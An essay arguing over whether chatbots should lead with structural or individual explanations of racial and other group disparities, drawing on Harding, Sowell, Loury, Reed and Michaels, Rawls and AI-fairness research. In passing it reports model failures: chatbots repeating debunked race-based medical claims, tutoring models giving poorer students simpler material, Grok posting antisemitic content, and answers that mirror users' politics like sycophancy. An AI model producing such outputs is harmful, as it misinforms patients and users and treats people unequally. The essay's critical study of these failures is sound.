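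Rules that don't mention race can hide the role of institutions in the same way. *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) discusses an algorithm that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care. Someone who looked only at its inputs would have found nothing about race, but it used each patient's predicted cost as a stand-in for how ill they were. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm rated the Black patients as healthier. Obermeyer and colleagues, who discovered the problem in 2019, calculated that correcting it would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

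*Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2019) makes a broader case against colour-blindness, the policy of treating everyone alike regardless of race. It draws on critical race theory to criticise tests under which an algorithm counts as fair when some statistic, such as its rate of false alarms, is equal across racial groups. Such tests treat race as a fixed attribute, like height, and the groups as interchangeable. Hanna and colleagues think race is better understood as a product of institutions and of relations between people. They want researchers to study the effects of racism instead of the effects of "race", because naming race itself as the cause of a health gap invites readers to look for a biological cause.

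They also point out that race is several variables. How strangers classify a person matters most for discrimination, while how people classify themselves may matter more for voting. Some sociologists have found that people who lose a job or go to prison become more likely to report a lower-status racial category. If so, part of a measured racial gap may exist because the outcome changed how people report their race. Other sociologists attribute much of that finding to survey error.

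All this shows that leaving out institutions can mislead, but not that the omission always helps the powerful or one political side. Existing institutions include civil rights law, union seniority rules and progressive taxes as well as exclusionary zoning, and an answer that ignores institutions protects whichever of them is at fault from criticism. An individual explanation is also not necessarily a defence of the status quo, since someone who attributes the earnings gap to reading scores may want to overhaul the schools.

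So claim 2 holds in a weaker form. An answer that doesn't mention institutions hides one set of things that people could change. That is a good reason to mention institutions, and an equally good reason for a structural answer to mention skills and family circumstances, which people can also change.

Mohamed and colleagues use decolonial theory, which traces present inequalities to colonial patterns of power, often by contrasting a powerful centre with a dependent periphery. They warn that, used carelessly, this contrast reduces people's lives to binaries such as "powerful and oppressed". They also warn against grand narratives of injustice and speaking for the oppressed, and they recommend adding other methods, including economic analysis. They propose that developers examine hidden assumptions as part of ordinary technical work, learn from the people a system affects, and build political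 communities with them. A developer could do all of this without deciding which cause a chatbot should name first.

### What people already believe

The best-known evidence for claim 3 is a 1977 quiz experiment by the psychologists Lee Ross, Teresa Amabile and Julia Steinmetz. They randomly assigned students to be questioners or contestants. The questioners wrote difficult questions from their own knowledge, and the contestants missed most of them. Contestants and observers knew how the game worked but still rated the questioners as more knowledgeable, because they underestimated the advantage of choosing the questions.

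People in the experiment overlooked a structural advantage that was in plain view, but this does not show that most people overlook structure when they think about race. Since the 1970s, General Social Survey interviewers have asked Americans why Black Americans have worse jobs, incomes and housing. Large shares of respondents blame discrimination, and Democrats blame it much more often than Republicans do. A chatbot that always favoured structural explanations would help users who had never thought about institutions, but it would push others further in the direction they already leaned.

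Chatbots' answers also differ from people's beliefs. A model learns from text by journalists and academics as well as everybody else, so its answers might overstate the role of personal traits, of institutions, or of each on different topics. Only testing the answers can establish which, and a correction in the wrong direction would make them worse.

### Why structure in particular?

Even if claims 1 to 3 were true without qualification, they would not justify "structure first", because a critic could make a matching argument for the opposite default. The critic could say that every answer selects causes, that leaving out personal choices favours people who would rather not examine their own, and that psychologists have found that people tend to blame circumstances for their failures, so a chatbot should lead with choices. Anyone who rejects that argument but accepts the original needs a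 reason to favour structure.

One argument for the default is about knowledge and comes from standpoint theory. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory*, the theory's main claim is that the social positions of women and other disadvantaged groups can become especially good starting points for inquiry, including inquiry into the lives of the privileged.

Harding's argument for this begins with a weakness in ordinary scientific method. When researchers repeat one another's experiments, they tend to expose any effect of their values on the results if those values differ, but not if they all share the same assumption. If every scientist in a field believes that women are naturally suited to housework, no amount of replication will bring that belief into question. Someone who doesn't share the belief has to question it, and people who fare badly under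 a social order have the most reason to ask why it works as it does.

Harding calls the resulting standard "strong objectivity". It requires researchers to examine their own community's beliefs as critically as they examine their subject. Her later *Objectivity for Sciences from Below* defends it against the "weak objectivity" of science that claims to be free of values. Harding is not a relativist, because she thinks many sexist theories are false and some starting points produce less distorted accounts than others. She also avoids the objection that Randall Kennedy raised against treating race as a credential, because in her view anyone can start from marginalised lives. Her examples are Hegel, who was not a slave, and Marx, who was not a factory worker.

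This could supply the missing premise, but Harding limits it. She writes that marginalised lives provide "the scientific problems and the research agendas—not the solutions". The answers may lie elsewhere, for instance in the conduct of the people who make policy. A researcher applying her theory to the earnings gap would ask what Black workers encounter when they look for a job, but discrimination might not turn out to be the largest cause. A user who asks a chatbot for an explanation wants the results of the inquiry, so a good starting point for research is not always what the chatbot should report first.

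Harding's standard of strong objectivity also applies to the people who build chatbots. If nearly everyone who writes a company's guidelines takes structural explanations for granted, they would need to examine that assumption, perhaps by starting from the lives of people who find such explanations condescending. Harding would not treat all shared assumptions alike, since she holds that values that advance democracy have tended to produce less distorted beliefs. Testing that historical claim requires an independent way of deciding which values advance democracy. Otherwise its supporters could dismiss any counterexample by saying that the values involved did not really advance democracy.

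The missing premise could instead be moral. Critical theory, which began with the Frankfurt School of German philosophers in the 1930s, aims to diagnose society and to change it so that people are free from domination. Some ethicists argue that AI ethics already works this way, because principles such as privacy and transparency protect people's power to act, while justice and accountability protect them from the power of others. Mühlhoff (2025) urges AI ethicists to ally themselves with critical theories, including critical race theory and disability studies, and to analyse structures of power. If explanations should help free people from domination, a chatbot has a reason to put answers that expose unequal power first.

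This premise leads to the conclusion only for people who accept it. An ethicist can announce an aim and let readers judge the work by it, but a user who asks why one group earns less has not agreed to any such aim. A critical theorist should also notice that the chatbot's developer has power. A company that decides which causes millions of people hear about first, without telling them, exercises the kind of influence that critical theorists try to expose. A power analysis may therefore support telling users how the causes in an answer were chosen at least as strongly as it supports leading with structural causes.

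The most practical argument for the default compares the harms of two mistakes. Let p be the chance that institutions are a main cause of some gap, M the harm of omitting them when they are, and W the harm of leading with them when they are not. If a chatbot could only lead with institutions or omit them, it should lead whenever p is greater than W / (M + W), which is one in four if omission is three times as harmful. That low threshold would favor the default, but a chatbot can also mention institutions without leading with them, which avoids most of the harm of omission at little risk of the other harm. The values of p, M and W also vary from question to question, so the argument supports judging each case separately.

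### Governing when identity comes up

Dunivin and colleagues propose something close to that, which they call "bias negotiation". The model works out whether group identity matters to a request and, if so, how to use it. This applies to more than explanations of disparities. A model might need it to help a parent describe a child's behaviour to a doctor, since clinicians have often missed autism in girls, or to draft a counteroffer to a firm in Japan.

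Under the proposal, a model considers factors such as who is affected, how strong the evidence about the group is, and who has power over whom. It weighs "harm by omission", such as overlooking a risk that falls mainly on one group, against "harm by invocation", such as stereotyping. It can then ask a question, add structural context, express uncertainty, revise its answer when the user objects, or "bracket" identity by setting it aside and explaining why.

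The proposal is conditional and does not require structure to come first in every answer. Dunivin and colleagues would have a model introduce structural context when it changes what a competent judgment would be. They say that identity will often be irrelevant, as when recommending a museum or writing code. The question "Why do Black Americans earn less than white Americans?" makes group identity relevant, and an answer that left out institutions would be incompetent. For a Black user who wants a cover letter proofread, an unprompted paragraph on hiring discrimination would probably be an intrusion.

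The procedure also depends on values that it does not supply. Dunivin and colleagues write that developers must commit to a normative position, such as (put "crudely") a libertarian or an egalitarian one, because these positions differ on what counts as harm. They even describe xAI's Grok posting antisemitic material in July 2025 as a socially regressive form of bias negotiation. Two companies could therefore follow the same procedure and reach opposite defaults on the earnings question.

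Their evidence that models can use knowledge about groups well is modest. They gave GPT-4o angry one-star reviews of doctors and asked whether a man or a woman had written each one, using first names to determine the correct answers. At first the model said "woman" almost every time and was right 53% of the time. When the prompt told it to consider emotional expression and writing style, accuracy rose to 62% overall and 70% among the 79 reviews where it cited those cues. Knowledge of group tendencies helped, but the model still attributed 62% of the men's reviews to women, which weighs against letting a chatbot draw conclusions about individuals from such tendencies.

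### When ignoring groups gives the wrong answer

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), by Angelina Wang and colleagues, makes a stronger case against colour-blind models. Most fairness tests reward a model for treating groups identically, but Wang and colleagues wrote about 16,000 questions on which a model should sometimes treat them differently. Some questions concern facts, such as the American law that requires men, but not women, to register for a possible military draft. Others involve values. For example, calling Muslims terrorists may do more harm than calling girls terrorists, because the first insult draws on an existing stereotype. The researchers scored models both on distinguishing between groups when they should and on treating them the same otherwise.

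A study of ten models found that the ability to recognize when group differences matter is distinct from what the usual fairness tests measure, and that common methods of reducing bias could make it worse. This supports the complaint that models can learn to be fair by ignoring groups, but it doesn't directly support making structural analysis the default. A model can correctly answer who must register for the draft without taking any position on why groups differ in income, and a model that brought up group differences everywhere would fail the half of the test where they are irrelevant.

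The most directly relevant evidence for the structural case comes from medicine, where an explanation that focuses on the individual can rest on a false claim about biology. Kidney specialists use a patient's level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. A widely used equation from 2009 multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black, so a score of 18 became 20.9. In the United States, patients can start accruing time on the transplant waiting list at a score of 20 or below, so the multiplier could delay a transplant. In 2021 an American task force recommended an equation without race.

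In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (2023), Jesutofunmi Omiye and colleagues tested whether chatbots still repeated debunked racial claims about medicine. They asked four models nine questions, five times each. Every model endorsed at least one of these claims at least once, and two justified the kidney adjustment with false statements about Black people's muscle mass. The result is good evidence that training text can pass on this error, but it is weak evidence of how often current chatbots make it, because the models tested are now several generations old.

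Hanna and colleagues point out that treating race as a natural category hides the environmental and social causes of a health gap. A model that routinely checked for those causes might have been slower to repeat the claim about muscle mass, but the current equation would have helped more. A chatbot that always led with social causes when asked about kidney failure in Black Americans could also bury information that matters to patients, such as the higher risk of kidney disease from variants of the APOL1 gene, which are common among people with recent West African ancestry. Hanna and colleagues allow for such genetic causes by distinguishing genetic ancestry from race. The medical evidence supports rejecting false biological claims and giving social causes where the evidence points to them, but it does not support making structural analysis the default.

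### The students described as poor

*Compounding Disadvantage* (Gupta, Patil and colleagues, 2026), a large recent audit, suggests more caution in citing bias against disadvantaged users as a further reason for models to think structurally. The researchers asked four models to teach mathematics and science to fictional students. They wrote 100 student profiles for India and 100 for the United States, varying income, disability, type of college, and caste or race, among other things. No profile included information about the student's ability. In one task, the model chose among five worked problems of increasing difficulty. In another, it wrote its own explanation, and the researchers estimated the text's school grade level by averaging three readability formulas.

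All four models gave more complex material to students described as high-income than to those described as low-income. The effect sizes ran from d = 0.21 to d = 0.81, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen explanation for a high-income student would be more complex than one for a low-income student about 56% of the time at the smallest effect size and 72% at the largest. In GPT-4o-mini's answers to American students on one set of problems, the average was grade 11.2 for high-income students and grade 10.6 for low-income students. When traits were combined, explanations for the most and least privileged profiles differed by up to 2.55 grades.

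Race and caste labels mostly made no significant difference after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. GPT-4o-mini did write simpler explanations for students at historically Black colleges than for those in the Ivy League (d = 0.28), but the gap was nearly as large for community college students (d = 0.24), so college prestige may explain both results.

Readability is a crude measure of teaching. Gupta and colleagues do not claim to know which level would help a student most, and a plainer explanation is often better. They print one model's two answers to an electric circuit problem, written at grade 18.7 for a privileged student and grade 8.4 for a disabled, low-income student from a rural area. Both answers subtract the lamp's voltage from the supply voltage as though the two peaked together, which is wrong in this kind of circuit, and the grade levels do not reflect the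 error. Still, the simpler answer used so much of its limited length on basic definitions that it had no room for the advanced steps. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

The models responded to the student's social position when they should have found out what the student already knew, which is close to the opposite of colour-blindness. Structural analysis might not have helped and could have made matters worse, because a model could infer from the underfunding of poor students' schools that this student needs an easier explanation. That pattern may hold on average and still be a bad guide to the person asking. Gupta and colleagues recommend offering explanations at several levels and letting learners choose, which requires no theory of why poorer students might have fallen behind.

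## The case against making it the default

Opponents of a structure-first default include free-market economists, who think it exaggerates discrimination, and socialists, who think it draws attention away from class. These opponents would answer the earnings question differently, and accepting one of their arguments may mean rejecting another. Other objections concern the people who use chatbots and apply whatever the causes of the earnings gap.

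A developer could also choose the opposite default and have a chatbot always lead with individual explanations, such as skills, schooling and effort. An objection that applies equally to both defaults is an objection to fixed defaults in general, and does not support individual explanations.

### Naming the cause before looking at the evidence

Thomas Sowell, an economist at the Hoover Institution, has argued for decades that a disparity is not by itself evidence of discrimination. In *Discrimination and Disparities* (2018), he attacks what he calls the "invincible fallacy", the belief that groups would do equally well without unequal treatment or innate differences. A 2021 review for the Independent Institute quotes his description of this belief as "in defiance of both logic and facts".

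Sowell thinks unequal outcomes are normal because success usually has several prerequisites. Early (2018) explains in *The Black Conservative Lion in Winter* that lacking even one can greatly change the outcome. Small differences therefore multiply. Suppose a career requires five things, and having one doesn't affect the chance of having another. If members of one group have a 90% chance of each, about 59% will have all five. If members of another group have an 80% chance of each, only about 33% will. Members of the first group are then 1.8 times as likely to qualify, before any employer has made a decision.

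Sowell also cites disparities that discrimination can't easily explain. In *Discrimination, Economics, and Culture*, he notes that people of Cambodian ancestry owned four-fifths of California's doughnut shops. Malaysia's Chinese minority earned more than 400 engineering degrees in the 1960s while the Malay majority earned four, even though Malays had preferential access to financial aid. Neither minority had the power to keep others out. Age differences alone can also produce an earnings gap. In the Washington Examiner's *Taking on the ‘invincible fallacy’* (2018), Sowell gives the median age of Japanese Americans as 50 and that of Hispanic Americans as 26, so one would expect Japanese Americans to earn more even if employers treated everyone alike.

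Sowell calls the effects of discrimination "an empirical question, not a foregone conclusion". *Race Discrimination*, a review of economic research, likewise reports substantial evidence that discrimination exists but little knowledge of how much it contributes to disparities. If Sowell is right, a chatbot that offers discrimination as the first explanation whenever a user mentions a gap between groups is assuming the answer.

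Sowell's warning against hasty inference is stronger than his case for other causes. His calculation with five prerequisites doesn't explain why the chances differ. If the prerequisites include a good local school and a relative who can recommend you for a job, the structural explanation still applies to who has them. Sowell also reports that Black, white and Hispanic men aged 29 with an IQ of 100 who worked all year each averaged between $25,000 and $26,000 in 1989, but this comparison leaves out anyone whom discrimination kept out of work. He cites a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston study which found that Black and Hispanic mortgage applicants had heavier debts and poorer credit histories than white applicants. He omits the study's main result, that race still affected lenders' decisions, though much less, after the researchers allowed for such differences.

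People can accept Sowell's rule about evidence without accepting his politics. In *A Review of Thomas Sowell's Discrimination and Disparities*, Doleac (2021) sees far more reason to be hopeful about government than Sowell does, and calls for more experiments and rigorous evaluation.

The economist Glenn Loury also wants evidence first, but his position is harder to classify. In *Why Does Racial Inequality Persist?* (2019), he contrasts two narratives. In the "bias narrative", racism holds Black Americans back and white society has to reform. In the "development narrative", many young Black people lack the experiences, influences and resources that build useful skills and habits, and Black Americans themselves must do much of the work of changing that. In a 2020 lecture at MIT, he said the bias narrative is about labour demand, or what employers do, and the development narrative is about labour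 supply, or what workers bring.

He illustrates the difference with school discipline. In an invented example, a district has equal numbers of Black and white students and suspends 100 Black students and 50 white students in a year. If Black students caused 200 disruptive incidents and white students caused 100, the schools responded to both groups in the same way, and the causes of the disparity lie mostly outside the school. If each group caused 150 incidents, the schools punished Black students twice as often for the same conduct, and a civil rights investigation would make sense. The suspension figures alone can't show which is true. The incident counts could also mislead if teachers report Black students more readily than white students for the same behavior.

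Loury objects to the phrase "structural racism" for a similar reason. He thinks people who use it often beg the question, because they don't specify which structures they mean or how race is involved. That is a fair complaint about the label, but it doesn't apply to the seniority explanation of the General Motors layoffs.

Loury's own development narrative is also largely structural. He distinguishes "reward bias", which limits what Black people receive for the skills they have, from "development bias", which blocks their access to the resources they need to develop skills. Children get many of these resources informally, from parents, neighbours and friends, and racial stigma keeps some Black people out of the networks that provide them. Loury applies the same reasoning to family life. Few white men marry Black women, and he argues that more intermarriage would change how Black men and women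 deal with one another. He therefore thinks it is wrong to attribute the high rate of births outside marriage simply to "black culture". He calls it "a significant error of social cognition" to blame a group's culture while overlooking the wider society that helped to produce it.

The argument from inquiry therefore applies equally to an individualist default. A chatbot that always opened with study habits and family breakdown would also name the cause in advance. Loury sometimes comes close to doing this, as when he writes that nobody really believes white racism explains why young Black men kill one another. That claim is about his opponents' sincerity and offers no evidence about the killings.

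A chatbot should lead with structure only when the evidence about the particular gap favours it, as it sometimes will. A defender of the structural default could reply that every inquiry has to start somewhere, and Loury himself accepts that several accounts can fit the same facts. But, as with Harding's standpoint theory, a good starting point for research need not be what a chatbot tells users first.

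### Equal groups in an unequal society

The political scientist Adolph Reed and the literary critic Walter Benn Michaels object from the left. In *The Trouble with Disparity* (2020), they agree that racism is real and that opposing it is necessary, but deny that it is the main source of American inequality today. They argue that people who focus on racial gaps have replaced the goal of equality with "proportional inequality", in which each group has its share of rich and poor.

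This could happen in a hypothetical society with ten people in group A and ten in group B. Four jobs pay $200,000 and sixteen pay $30,000, and at first members of group A hold three of the four higher-paying jobs.

| | Pay in good and bad jobs | Average in A | Average in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $200,000 and $30,000 | $81,000 | $47,000 | $34,000 |
| One good job passes from A to B | $200,000 and $30,000 | $64,000 | $64,000 | $0 |
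| Nobody changes jobs, but taxes and transfers narrow incomes | $120,000 and $50,000 | $71,000 | $57,000 | $14,000 |

Moving one good job from one group to the other closes the gap between them, but sixteen of the twenty people still earn $30,000. Redistribution gives each of those sixteen an extra $20,000 and cuts the gap by more than half without considering group membership.

In a longer version of *The Trouble with Disparity*, Reed and Michaels find something similar in American incomes, using work by the sociologist Robert Manduca. Between 1968 and 2016, the median Black income rose from the 25th to the 35th percentile of the national distribution. But an income at the 25th percentile in 1968 equalled 55% of the national average, while one at the 35th percentile in 2016 equalled only 48%, because income had become much more concentrated at the top. A chatbot that explained the persistence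 of the racial income gap by discrimination alone would miss the effect of this concentration.

Reed and Michaels make the same point about care workers. Among home health aides, nursing assistants and similar workers, the median hourly wage was $14.42 for white men and $12.84 for Black women. Closing that gap would give the women another $1.58 an hour. Reed and Michaels regard anyone earning less than $20 an hour as financially precarious. Raising everyone to $20 would give the women another $7.16 an hour and also close the gap.

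The best reply to Reed and Michaels is that they partly change the subject. A user who asks why Black Americans earn less than white Americans wants to know about that gap, and redistribution doesn't explain why one group has most of the good jobs. Reed and Michaels concede some of this, since they want "serious anti-discrimination measures" alongside redistribution. Monthly Review's *The Retreat from Race and Class* accuses some left-wing intellectuals of abandoning race altogether.

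Some of Reed and Michaels's evidence is also less decisive than it looks. They cite the policy analyst Matt Bruenig's calculation that eliminating the wealth gap between the poorer half of white families and the poorer half of Black families would remove only 3% of the overall racial gap. But that calculation uses averages, which depend heavily on the fortunes of the very rich. In the Federal Reserve's 2019 survey, the median white family had about $188,000 in wealth and the median Black family about $24,000, a difference that matters a great deal to a family in the middle. Reed and Michaels also write that anti-racism "functions more as a misdirection that justifies inequality", which is open to Jon Elster's objection to explaining things by whom they benefit. Rich people may well find anti-racist training cheaper than higher taxes, but that doesn't establish why anti-racism became popular.

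Reed and Michaels would object even more to an individualist default. They criticise a 2018 study of social mobility by Raj Chetty and colleagues for recommending remedies such as mentoring for Black boys, which they see as part of a long tradition of assuming that "fixing the disparities requires fixing people". A chatbot that led with skills and effort would leave out the overall distribution of pay, as would one that led with race. They therefore object to treating race as the only structure that matters, which gives a chatbot reason to explain both who gets the good jobs and why the other jobs pay so little.

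### One company's theory for everybody

A critic could take no position on what causes the gap and still object to a company choosing among the explanations. People with very different moral views use the same chatbots for recipes, homework and tax forms. According to the argument from legitimacy, a developer should not favour one contested theory of society in its answers to all of them, even if it sincerely believes the theory. The philosopher John Rawls made a related argument about the state in *Political Liberalism* (1993), holding that laws on fundamental questions need reasons that citizens with different moral outlooks could all reasonably accept.

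Structural analysis is contested partly because people use its terms differently. Sowell says many Americans think "discrimination" occurs when people of different races face different rules, while others think it also occurs when a Black child has a smaller chance than a white child of becoming an executive, even under identical rules. A chatbot that attributes a gap to "discrimination" without defining the word may take a side without the user noticing. Loury makes a similar point about "structural racism", which he says often seems to be a call for solidarity as much as an explanation, and he describes the idea as "only one among many plausible narratives".

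Newspaper readers usually know roughly where their paper stands, but people may take a general-purpose chatbot's answer for a neutral summary. They may not even know which model they are using when it runs inside another company's product. This weakens the reply that a company, unlike a government, can take sides as newspapers and publishers do, because people who dislike one can choose another.

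A more serious reply is that a controversial claim can still be well supported. If a developer avoided leading with anything many people dispute, a campaign of denial could push a sound finding out of the chatbot's answers. Treating the denial as an equally good view would be false balance. So the argument from legitimacy works better against contested moral premises than against contested facts. A chatbot can state plainly that Black women lost their jobs because of a seniority rule and leave users to judge whether the rule was unjust.

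The same restraint applies to making individual explanations the default. The belief that people mostly get what their talents and choices deserve is also a contested moral theory, and a chatbot that always started with people's choices would encourage it. Replacing one default with the other wouldn't make the company's influence any more legitimate.

### Answering the category instead of the person

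Suppose a user mentions that she is Black and asks how to pay off $4,000 of credit card debt. If the chatbot begins with the history of the racial wealth gap, what it says may be true, but it delays the repayment plan she needs.

Such an answer could be insulting as well as unhelpful. Discussing violence in poor neighbourhoods, Loury argues that treating it as the inevitable result of history makes the residents "mere puppets" and, in the extreme, "robs them of their human dignity". Debt is a much smaller matter, but a user might reasonably resent an answer that assumed her finances were beyond her control.

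Mentioning a user's race is not always disrespectful, though. In *Treating People as Individuals*, Eidelson (2013) argues that we can generalise about people and still respect them as individuals. For him, this respect is based on autonomy. It means giving reasonable weight to what we know of how people have shaped their own lives, and not belittling their capacity to choose. In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, he goes further and argues that respect can require racial inferences. If a Black homeowner mentions that an appraiser valued her house well below similar houses nearby, a chatbot should raise the possibility of discrimination and explain how to challenge the valuation. She may not have thought of it, and the information gives her more control over what happens next.

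Sowell's work suggests a practical way to decide between these cases. He distinguishes between judging people by what one knows about them and guessing from the average of their group. Ben O'Neill, reviewing his book for the Independent Institute, gives the example of employers who check every applicant's criminal record. Sowell reports that they tend to hire more young Black men than employers who don't, because, he explains, employers without the records guess from the group's higher crime rate. A chatbot can also ask instead of guessing. It can ask the woman with the debt about her income, her interest rate and any charges she doesn't recognise.

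Leading with personal responsibility can be equally disrespectful. If a man loses his job when a factory closes and asks for help with his rent, a lecture on saving would treat him as just another person who can't manage money. The models that gave simpler lessons to students described as poor made a similar mistake without applying any theory of society.

So when people ask for practical help, neither kind of social explanation should come first. The answer should discuss institutions when they affect what the person can do, for example when a lender has charged an illegal fee. This objection barely applies to the earnings question, because that question is already about groups.

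### American categories in other countries

In 1999 the French sociologists Pierre Bourdieu and Loïc Wacquant accused American foundations of exporting American ideas about race to Brazil, including a division into black and white that they thought fitted the country badly. Brazilians have long recognised many categories between the two. A chatbot that learned about race mainly from American writing could spread the same ideas to far more people than any foundation reaches.

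The sociologist Edward Telles thought the accusation exaggerated American influence. In *US Foundations and Racial Reasoning in Brazil* (2003), he points out that Brazil had a black movement from the 1930s and that leading Brazilian academics used the categories black and white before American foundations arrived. The Ford Foundation began working on race in Brazil only around 1980. Telles ran Ford's human rights programme there from 1997 to 2000, so he was partly defending his own work, but the dates support him.

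Telles agrees that Brazil and the United States differ. Brazil has much less residential segregation, for example. But he warns against inferring that Brazil has less racism, since men and women live in the same households and nobody concludes from this that sexism doesn't exist. He reports that inequality between white and nonwhite people was greater in Brazil than in the United States.

Telles's argument also weakens one of Sowell's comparisons. Sowell wrote that few people would doubt that Black Americans had faced more prejudice than Black Brazilians, yet Black Americans had higher incomes, both absolutely and relative to white people. He concluded that discrimination is only one factor among many and not necessarily the most powerful. Telles disputes the premise because he thinks Brazilian racism was at least as insidious in several respects. Someone who looks for American forms of racism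 in other countries may therefore underestimate the racism there, so imported categories can make structural causes look weaker as well as stronger.

Since 1950, Indian law has used religion to limit who counts as a member of a Scheduled Caste, a status that gives access to reserved places in universities and public jobs. Many Dalits, once called "untouchables", have been unable to claim it because their families converted to Christianity or Islam. A chatbot that described caste as India's version of race could easily miss that rule, even though it is a clear structural cause of disadvantage. In France, the state generally doesn't collect statistics on race, so researchers often compare people by where their parents were born. A good answer about "the racial pay gap in France" would have to begin by explaining that no official figure exists.

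In *Resolving the Trouble with Race*, Wacquant thinks that terms such as "structural racism" create more trouble than they resolve, but he rejects the idea that race is a purely Western invention. His example is Japan's Burakumin, whom other Japanese people treated for centuries as innately inferior and defiling, although no physical feature set them apart. A chatbot that looked only for differences in skin colour would overlook them.

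Individual explanations can also fit some places poorly. Attributing low pay to a lack of qualifications assumes that employers hire qualified strangers, which is a poor assumption where jobs go mainly to relatives, members of the same caste or supporters of the ruling party. Still, the argument from place applies most strongly to the racial part of structural analysis. The question of which rules and resources put people in different positions is relevant anywhere, but a chatbot needs local evidence to determine whether race, caste, religion, region or something else divides them.

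## The case for a default that sets out several explanations

Most objections to a chatbot that always leads with structural explanations apply equally to one that always leads with explanations based on skills and effort. The obvious alternative is to set out several explanations and tell the user how well the evidence supports each.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written something like this default into their rules. The main worry is false balance, which means presenting two views as equally supported when the evidence clearly favours one. A chatbot can mostly avoid this, but only if it handles questions of fact differently from questions of value.

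### Neutrality between ways of life

The philosophical root of this argument is John Rawls's *Political Liberalism*. Rawls started from the observation that free people end up with different religions, moralities and ideas of a good life, even when they all think carefully and honestly. He called such an outlook, for example Catholicism or utilitarianism, a comprehensive doctrine. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) quotes one meaning of neutrality that Rawls discussed, in which the state does nothing "intended to favor or promote any particular comprehensive doctrine".

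Neutrality in this sense depends on what is intended. Compulsory schooling can be neutral in its aim even if it causes some religious communities to shrink. Rawls thought neutrality of effect was impracticable. By the same reasoning, an accurate answer about earnings may move some readers to the left or right without being partisan.

Rawls's idea fits a company's chatbot only by analogy, because a company lacks a state's power to tax and imprison people who can't easily leave. Rawls also left churches and universities free to argue from their own doctrines, so a chatbot built by a church or a socialist party wouldn't violate his rules. His reason for neutrality still partly applies to chatbots, and the analogy gets stronger as people with different outlooks come to depend on the same few chatbots.

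Comprehensive doctrines are also mostly about how to live, while the earnings question is largely about causes. Rawls allowed officials to rely on uncontroversial science. So his neutrality, like the argument from legitimacy, gives a chatbot no reason to soften a well-supported finding.

### Eight ways to approximate neutrality

Every answer selects some causes, and Fisher and colleagues argue that full neutrality is impossible for other reasons too. A position midway between left and right is still a political position. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, which some political movements reject. Saying nothing tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. And because a model generates text partly by chance, even one that was balanced on average would give some slanted answers.

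"Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible — But Here Is How to Approximate It" draws on the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and proposes eight techniques for getting closer to it. Four apply to a single answer, three to a whole system, and one to the market.

| Level | Technique | What a user who asks the earnings question gets | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | No answer | The user learns nothing |
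| Answer | Avoidance | A related fact, such as the size of the gap, but no causes | The user may find it confusing or evasive |
| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | All the explanations that reasonable people hold | Length, and the risk of false balance |
| Answer | Output transparency | A partial answer with a label that says so | The answer can still sway the user |
| System | Uniform neutrality | The same answer as every other user | It ignores what this user needs |
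| System | Reflective neutrality | An answer that matches the user's own politics | It reinforces what the user already believes |
| System | System transparency | An ordinary answer, plus published information about the model's leanings | The leanings remain |
| Market | Neutrality through diversity | Different answers from competing chatbots | The user has to compare them |

Refusal and avoidance are poor choices for the earnings question. A user who learns only the size of the gap will probably assume the cause they already believed in. Fisher and colleagues add that even a bare fact can seem like an endorsement. If someone asks what share of a budget should go to schools and the model replies with the current share, some readers will take that as a recommendation.

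Uniform and reflective neutrality contradict each other. Under uniform neutrality, a model gives different users roughly the same answer, or M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), where M(x) is its answer to question x, and K and L are what it knows about two different users. This rules out telling liberals about discrimination and conservatives about family structure, but a chatbot that led with discrimination for everybody would still pass, despite its slant. Reflective neutrality is named after the way therapists repeat a patient's thoughts back to them. In practice it would be hard to distinguish from sycophancy, and on a question about causes it would leave both liberals and conservatives worse informed.

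The other techniques depend more on the user. For system transparency, Fisher and colleagues suggest a "Political Nutrition Label" that would break down a model's leanings by type of issue, list likely sources of bias, and vary by country. But they also cite evidence that models can sway even people who know about the bias. Neutrality through diversity works only if the chatbots differ, and Fisher and colleagues thought that most current models leaned liberal. It also assumes that people will put the same question to more than one chatbot, which seems unlikely when someone is, for example, doing homework.

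Fisher and colleagues rate each technique on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and the user's control, and none passes on all five. Reasonable pluralism fails on safety and clarity. But a developer can combine techniques. For the earnings question, the most promising combination is a pluralist answer that stays the same across users and a published account of how the company wants the model to choose among causes.

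### Showing the range of reasonable answers

Fisher and colleagues relate reasonable pluralism to a proposal in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, some of whom worked on both papers. That paper introduced the name "Overton pluralism", now the usual term in machine learning for showing the range of reasonable answers. The name refers to the Overton window, the range of policies a society treats as acceptable at a given time.

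They distinguished Overton pluralism from two other ways a model can be pluralist. Suppose 60% of a population thinks discrimination is the main cause of the earnings gap and 40% thinks it isn't. An Overton-pluralist model explains both views in every answer. A "distributionally" pluralist model gives the first view in 60% of conversations and the second in 40%. A "steerable" model adopts whichever view the user requests.

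Matching the distribution of views in a population is useful to a researcher who wants to simulate an opinion survey. It would serve individual users badly, because most of them ask once and would see only one view. Steerability helps users who already know which perspective they want. That leaves Overton pluralism, in which a single answer presents the range of reasonable views, as the best fit for a default.

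A list of explanations can still mislead readers who take them all as rivals. Past discrimination and a gap in education, for example, may appear as separate explanations even though the first may partly explain the second. A good pluralist answer therefore has to distinguish explanations that compete from those that may be part of the same causal chain. If the evidence shows which causes matter most, the chatbot can list them in that order. If it doesn't, a developer could train the model to vary the order between conversations, so that no explanation always comes first.

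### Maximum equal approval

Overton pluralism doesn't include a way to tell whether an answer treats different views fairly. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes asking the people who hold those views. Surveyors would show an answer to people on each side of a dispute and ask whether it fairly represents their view, among others. Respondents don't have to agree with the answer or prefer it. The best answer has the highest approval that all sides reach at once, which Stray calls maximum equal approval.

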